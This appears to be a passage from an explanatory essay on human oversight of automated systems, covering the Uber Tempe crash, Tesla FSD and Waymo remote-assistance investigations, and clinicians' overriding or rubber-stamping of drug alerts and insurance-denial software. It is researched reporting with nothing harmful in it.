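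Bainbridge suggests having operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. A car owner could likewise drive some journeys herself. But practice will not help with failures that unfold within a few seconds and give no warning. For those, Bainbridge says, designers need a reliable automatic response. She adds that without one, nobody should build the plant unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

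Her half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks and does not apply exactly to driving, where there is usually more to see. A driver can also stop paying attention much sooner, as a fatal crash in Arizona showed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel.

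The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US accident investigation agency, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
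| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; held back the brakes for one second |
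| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not correctly predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

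Uber's engineers had also programmed the software to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. During that second, the software could check the danger or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, it would only slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

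The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real chance of avoiding the crash was probably somewhat lower.

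That left Vasquez, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, according to footage from a camera inside the car. She looked there 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

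The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A driver who relied on the car to alert her would not have had time, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised the emergency, would have been too late for most drivers.

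Uber had also made it harder for a safety driver to stay attentive. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It rarely checked the camera recordings for drivers who looked away. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. She had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award a few months before.

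The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not decide legal blame. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

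Vasquez's lawyer argued that, with only one person in the car, such a crash was "not a question of if but when". That does not excuse her, since watching the road was her job. But Uber knew that its system was experimental and would sometimes fail, and it still removed or weakened almost every other protection. Punishing the driver does little to prevent another crash if the company does not restore those protections.

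After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Its revised software also kept an object's movement history after reclassifying it, and could brake hard to make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different situation.

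### Supervised driving at Tesla

The safety driver in Tempe was a trained employee, but ordinary car owners do much the same job when they use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA has been investigating what happens when glare, fog or dust obscures their view.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the collision. Tesla has updated the part of the software that detects poor visibility, but its own analysis suggested the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have underreported crashes, partly because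 of limitations in how the company labelled its data.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. According to the opening document (NHTSA, 2026), it is meant to assess whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond.

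The agency was still gathering evidence in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the handover of control. The letter adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they had to step in. A driver may see fog without knowing how badly it affects the cameras.

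A separate investigation concerns mistakes that should be easier to see. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Chinese news agency report carried by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver can see a red light, but she may keep expecting the car to stop until it is too late to brake.

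The number of reported crashes is rising. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were in use in 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, a monthly record. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from partly redacted federal records. Researchers cannot tell from these counts alone whether the systems make driving more dangerous. They would also need to know how far the cars drove with the systems on and how often people crash on similar roads without them. A crash with the system on may also have been another driver's fault.

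In December 2023, after an earlier NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more controls and alerts to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its more basic system. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was good enough. Drivers also need a warning when the car is in trouble, and NHTSA is examining this in its current investigation of poor visibility.

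### What a camera can tell about a driver

A driver-monitoring camera estimates where the driver is looking. If she looks away for too long, the car can sound an alarm, and if she ignores it, the car can slow down or switch off automated driving. This works only if the car acts on the camera's estimates. The camera in Tempe recorded the driver, but nobody was watching the recording during the drive.

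The NTSB's data suggest what a live alarm might have done. Of Vasquez's 23 glances in the last three minutes, seven lasted at least three seconds. An alarm set to three seconds would have sounded during each of those seven, the last time about three seconds before the impact. That is slightly longer than an average takeover takes. The earlier alarms could have helped more, by making her put the phone away or prompting the company to end the drive. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

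Setting a distraction alarm involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold for a mammogram. A stricter alarm would catch more distraction, but it would also go off when drivers check a mirror or the dashboard, and they may learn to ignore it.

The camera also cannot detect whether a driver understands what she sees. She can look at the road while thinking about something else, or watch the car approach a red light and trust it to stop. If the drivers in NHTSA's visibility investigation were watching the road but did not know that the software had lost track of the car ahead, the camera would not have helped them.

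### Should a car without a driver have a steering wheel?

If people are unreliable at taking over, one response is to stop relying on them. A level 4 robotaxi does not need anyone on board to drive, and in 2026 American regulators began making it easier to build one without manual controls.

In June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive, and this was still only a proposal at the end of July. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), these vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, and automated cars with manual controls would have to follow all the existing rules.

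On 30 July NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over the next two years. Zoox had already given free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla, which certified its Cybercab itself, plans to expand its Cybercab service to more cars and places while NHTSA examines the certification.

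NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argues that the agency is removing unnecessary barriers to innovation while keeping strong enforcement. Removing the controls could also improve safety. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, and has no duty to watch the road. If she grabbed the wheel in alarm, she might turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash.

Even a licensed driver can make a fatal mistake when overriding a car's automation. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The driver could not have made this mistake in a car without pedals. But this case does not show that overrides do more harm than good, because a fatal override leads to an investigation,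 while a driver who brakes in time to avoid a crash may never report it.

The main argument against removing the controls is that passengers lose their last means of stopping a car that has not detected its own mistake. Some passengers would use the controls well, particularly when the danger develops slowly, as when a car drives towards a flooded road. An emergency stop button could preserve some of this ability without letting passengers steer, though stopping suddenly in a fast lane or on a railway crossing can be dangerous. Someone may also need to move a broken-down car, and a police officer cannot get in and drive one that has no steering wheel or pedals.

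Another concern is that companies could remove manual controls before NHTSA finishes its rules for how safely automated vehicles must behave in real traffic. A stopping-distance test shows only that a car can stop when its software commands it to. The Volvo in Tempe had working brakes, but its software never commanded an emergency stop.

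## What can remote staff do for a driverless car?

A robotaxi can get stuck with nobody on board to take over, for example at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Companies therefore employ people in distant offices to help their cars.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote staff can advise a car while it drives itself (remote assistance) or drive it themselves (remote driving). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

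Markey had asked seven companies the same questions. Only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely in service. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. In China, Baidu and WeRide use remote drivers, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

Waymo's remote staff do not watch its cars between requests for help, so they can't assist a car that fails to detect a problem in time, as the Uber car in Tempe did. Zoox's staff do monitor its fleet, but they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

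Motional, another of the seven companies, described a typical request in its reply to Markey:

1. The car meets something unusual, such as temporary traffic controls at a pick-up point, and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends the remote centre information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can also see through the car's outside cameras.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.
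4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.
5. If remote help does not solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's system sends each request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the agent to draw a path round an obstacle. Agents answer within seconds on average, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car has resolved the question by itself before the answer arrives. The car can also reject or delay the advice. In one example Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

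### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, requiring other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

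Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The Waymo car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to go when it should not have. This is close to a false override, except that the agent only supplied information and the car's software made the decision.

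All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That protection works best when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. It is much weaker when the car requests help with a question it can't resolve, because it then has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

A wrong "no" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can send the car towards a child crossing the road rather than hold it up for a minute or so. The car should therefore need much stronger evidence to go than to wait, by the same logic that sets the threshold for recalling a woman after a mammogram. Waymo could, for example, require a second agent to confirm every "no". If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because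 both agents would be looking at the same images.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said what the agent could see, why the agent answered "No", or how the software weighed that answer against its own sensor data. Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. A delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still out when it drove off.

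The final report will probably take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The school bus problem also extends beyond this one answer. Waymo issued a software recall over it in December 2025, and the regulator NHTSA is now examining whether that fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

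Eleven days after the Austin incident, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from between two stopped cars. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Remote staff played no part until after the collision, when an agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At that speed a car covers about 15 metres in two seconds, so it cannot wait for a person's advice in an emergency. Waymo says it does not design its requests to remote staff for avoiding collisions.

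### What the companies told Senator Markey

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the seven companies' answers. The delays below are the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote centre, not including the time a person needs to look and answer.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where remote staff work | Can staff drive the car? |
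|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | United States | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140; 500 at worst | United States | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | United States | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | United States | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Half in the US, half in the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
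| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |

None of the companies disclosed how often their staff step in. May Mobility replied that its rate changes quickly and that companies have no standard way of counting, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests means little because the car resolves most of them alone. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would largely meet the objection.

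Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but it does not show whether remote interactions have become less frequent overall.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With that delay in each direction, a car moving at 10 miles an hour travels about 2.7 metres between something happening on the road and the remote driver's command reaching the car, even if the driver reacts instantly.

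Tesla told Markey that its staff drive a car remotely only as a last resort, to move one stuck in a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take control only at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car's software has to grant them access.

No one has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo and Zoox argue that delay matters much less for assistance than for remote driving, because the car remains in control and checks the advice against current conditions. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped in front of a fallen tree, but it could matter more when the agent is judging something that changes quickly, such as a police officer's hand signals.

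Markey also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says that it trains them in local American road rules and that a team in the United States handles the most complex cases, such as collisions. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice, but an audit of procedures does not measure how often agents give wrong answers. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so keeping all the work in the United States would not have prevented that error.

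In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff and said he was preparing legislation, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). He wants rules on where staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable.

### How many people does a fleet need?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although some of those cars are always parked or charging.

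Waymo does not publish its request rate, so suppose that each car asks for help once an hour and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then makes 3,000 requests an hour, and each agent handles about 43 of them:

43 × 30 seconds = 1,290 seconds, or 36% of an hour

Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, a combined average of about 24,000 miles every hour, so this assumption implies one request every eight miles.

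On these figures, about 25 of the 70 agents are busy at any moment. If the cars ask for help independently of one another, that number will usually stay between 15 and 35, so a car will almost never have to wait for a free agent. Sharing agents across several cities therefore works well as long as the cars need help at different times.

Suppose 800 cars in one city all request help at once. Even if all 70 agents are free, each has to deal with 11 or 12 requests, and the last car waits nearly six minutes. If the scene is confusing and each answer takes two minutes, the last car waits about 23 minutes. Each car may then have to request help again at the next junction.

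### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes they also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says it introduced this precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and that it worked in smaller power cuts.

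The cars coped fairly well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, as Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. Waymo had not stopped earlier partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

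Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of them, so the total overstates the number of cars waiting for an agent. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the hearing where officials pressed the company about its stalled cars.

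*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another car to make room for more crews, and a third car blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. Stalled cars also delayed public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

The emergency services had trouble reaching anyone who could help. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, but it thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

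Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. He has a good case. Asking for confirmation is a sensible rule for one uncertain car, but somebody at Waymo had to consider what would happen if hundreds of cars followed it on the same evening. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order, as Stanford CIS points out. An agent who sees only one car's request can't work out that order.

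Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions without asking remote staff (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision about an area can replace hundreds of separate checks. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the car might be wrong. Outsiders cannot judge how much this reduces safety without knowing how often remote staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo keeps such figures confidential.

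### What remote help costs

With 70 agents on duty at all times, the team works 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride uses, on average, less than two minutes of an agent's paid time. If an agent costs $30 an hour including overheads, remote assistance adds about 88 cents to the cost of a ride. The true figure could be lower, since half the staff work in the Philippines.

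Preparing for a citywide emergency costs more. To answer 800 simultaneous requests within two minutes, at 30 seconds each, Waymo would need 200 free agents. Keeping that many on duty all week would cost about $2.52 per ride, and most would usually have nothing to do. Keeping trained staff on call would be cheaper, if they could start work within minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give the number of extra staff, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

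Some work also has to be done at the car. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the power cut. Waymo knows of two more that emergency workers moved, while the SFMTA counted at least four such incidents. Even when a remote agent is available, someone may have to get into the car. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer moved a robotaxi that was in the way while talking to Waymo's staff. This took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), but the officer was not attending to the shooting during that time.

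From 1 July 2026, California law requires robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. This limits the time on hold, but the operator still needs to be able to move the car or quickly send someone who can.

Remote staff can also make mistakes that a car would not have made alone, as happened in Austin. Tiredness may make such mistakes more likely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while staff at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Neither company gave Markey error rates, so these arrangements are hard to compare.

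Waymo assesses its agents on accuracy and speed. When an agent makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining. Measuring speed helps keep queues short but can encourage agents to answer before looking carefully. Waymo could reduce that pressure by ignoring speed when it assesses answers about school buses and other cases where a mistake could injure someone.

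## What does a person need in order to overrule a system?

Doctors often have to check software's recommendations in a hurry, as do remote staff whom a robotaxi company grades on speed. Even if the doctors have a button for disagreeing, they may not be able to use it well.

A person can overrule a system effectively only if she has five things:

- Information: she can see enough of the case, and knows enough about the system's record, to tell when it is probably wrong.
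- Skill: she can do the task well enough herself to recognise a mistake.
- Time: she can look at the case properly before the decision takes effect.
- Authority: her decision stands, and she knows that it is hers to make.
- No penalty: disagreeing does not put her pay or her job at risk, or cost her much more work than agreeing.

Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. An excellent radiologist with two seconds per scan will miss most of what she could have found in two minutes.

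### Information and authority in the clinic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals have used software that warns of it. Sánchez describes an outside test of one such model, which had an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Wong and colleagues, who ran the test at the University of Michigan and published it in 2021, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. A doctor on the ward could hardly have worked this out, because she saw only the alarms for her own patients, and missed cases produced no alarm. To know how far to trust the model, she needed results from thousands of patients, which only the hospital or the manufacturer could collect.

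Doctors also have information that the software lacks or ignores. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of a common type of painkiller. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only 4% for those who had not. They evidently gave a lot of weight to the patient's history, which is reasonable, although a patient who tolerated a few tablets may still be harmed by a long course.

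A person may lack the authority to overrule a system even when the software has an override button. In Aberdeen, governance constraints helped prevent the team from recalibrating the mammography AI. In other cases, someone has the authority, but nobody is sure who. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Primary care staff overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they picked a reason that committed them to doing something later, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Some added comments that passed responsibility to another physician. A family doctor may well hesitate to change a drug that a kidney specialist prescribed, so the warning should go to whichever doctor is in charge of the treatment.

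### Drug alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and interrupts her with an alert if it finds a problem. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a learning system, but either way she has to decide within seconds whether to believe the alert.

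Doctors usually override the alerts they get when entering orders on a computer. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020, or 92.2%.

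In many of the reviewed studies, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether each override had been appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. In the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list, assessors approved at least 83% of allergy alert overrides. For drug interaction alerts, the approved shares in two intensive care studies were 0% and 82%. This gap probably reflects differences in the alerts and the assessors' criteria as well as in the doctors.

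Doctors dismiss alerts partly because so few of them matter. At one hospital, about one medication order in ten set off an alert, and *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of the 382 alerts it checked (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. At that rate, a doctor has to read about 14 alerts to find one that matters, which takes seven minutes if she spends 30 seconds on each. That might be worth it for a dangerous interaction, but few doctors have that time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can then become a habit.

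Overriding an alert wrongly can be dangerous. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed 496 overridden drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The drug combinations in the other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. The study covered only the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so others may have done better. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at actual harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

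Some hospitals use "hard stops", which prevent doctors from clicking past an alert. Poly and colleagues think these can reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them sparingly. But a hard stop blocks even doctors who have a good reason to go ahead. Removing the alerts that doctors rightly ignore is a better first step, because it gives them more time for the remaining alerts. The review suggests starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and the hospital's list of preferred medicines.

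Hospitals could also check whether doctors act on the reasons they give for overrides. The most common reason is some version of "will monitor". A doctor who then orders the blood test made a considered decision, while one who never does probably chose that reason because it was the quickest way to close the window.

### Insurance denials that doctors nearly always approve

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary, and a doctor employed by the insurer often has to sign the refusal. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment on the bill and flagged combinations that were not on Cigna's list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way,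 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each patient's file for three minutes would have taken 15,000 hours. No doctor can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were only signing the software's decisions.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it checked claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Patients could still end up with the bill. They could appeal, but according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of them to do so. The doctors who signed the denials therefore seldom heard about the wrong ones and had little chance to learn that the software made mistakes.

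Staff may also be punished for disagreeing with a system. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who missed that target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage, but employees are likely to treat a guide as an order if they can lose their jobs for departing from it. In 2024, ProPublica reported that a Cigna doctor, Debby Day, said her managers had pressed her to review cases faster and threatened to fire her.

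Patients have sued both companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the claims for breach of contract continue. The next month, a federal judge in California let part of a case against Cigna go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether the remaining claims were true. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs say that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. But very few patients appealed, and those who did probably had stronger cases than average, so the figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong.

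Several states have changed their laws since the reports. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not AI, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

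Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem ProPublica reported. Doctors were already signing Cigna's denials, so a law that requires only a doctor's decision could still allow denials in batches. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time per case, and a regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to tell whether a doctor had reviewed a case or only clicked to sign the denial.

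The hospital doctors rejected nearly everything their software flagged, and the insurer's doctors accepted nearly everything. Neither rate shows whether the doctors thought about the cases. A doctor who overrides 92% of alerts may be right almost every time if the alerts are poor, and a reviewer who approves 99% of outputs may be right if the system is excellent. Someone else has to re-examine a sample of the cases to assess the decisions, as the pharmacists did for drug alerts.

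### Does working with AI erode the skill to check it?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. A standard measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues published the most widely discussed study of deskilling in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training does not explain the drop.

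The result may have other explanations. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got AI, and patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. Total examinations, including those assisted by AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors in a hurry find fewer adenomas. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

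A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

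| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either the less experienced or the experienced doctors. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning and three found more.

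The trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range runs from a slight improvement to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish drop. The AI also made no measurable difference to their results while it was on, so they may not have relied on it much, in which case using it was unlikely to reduce their skill. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

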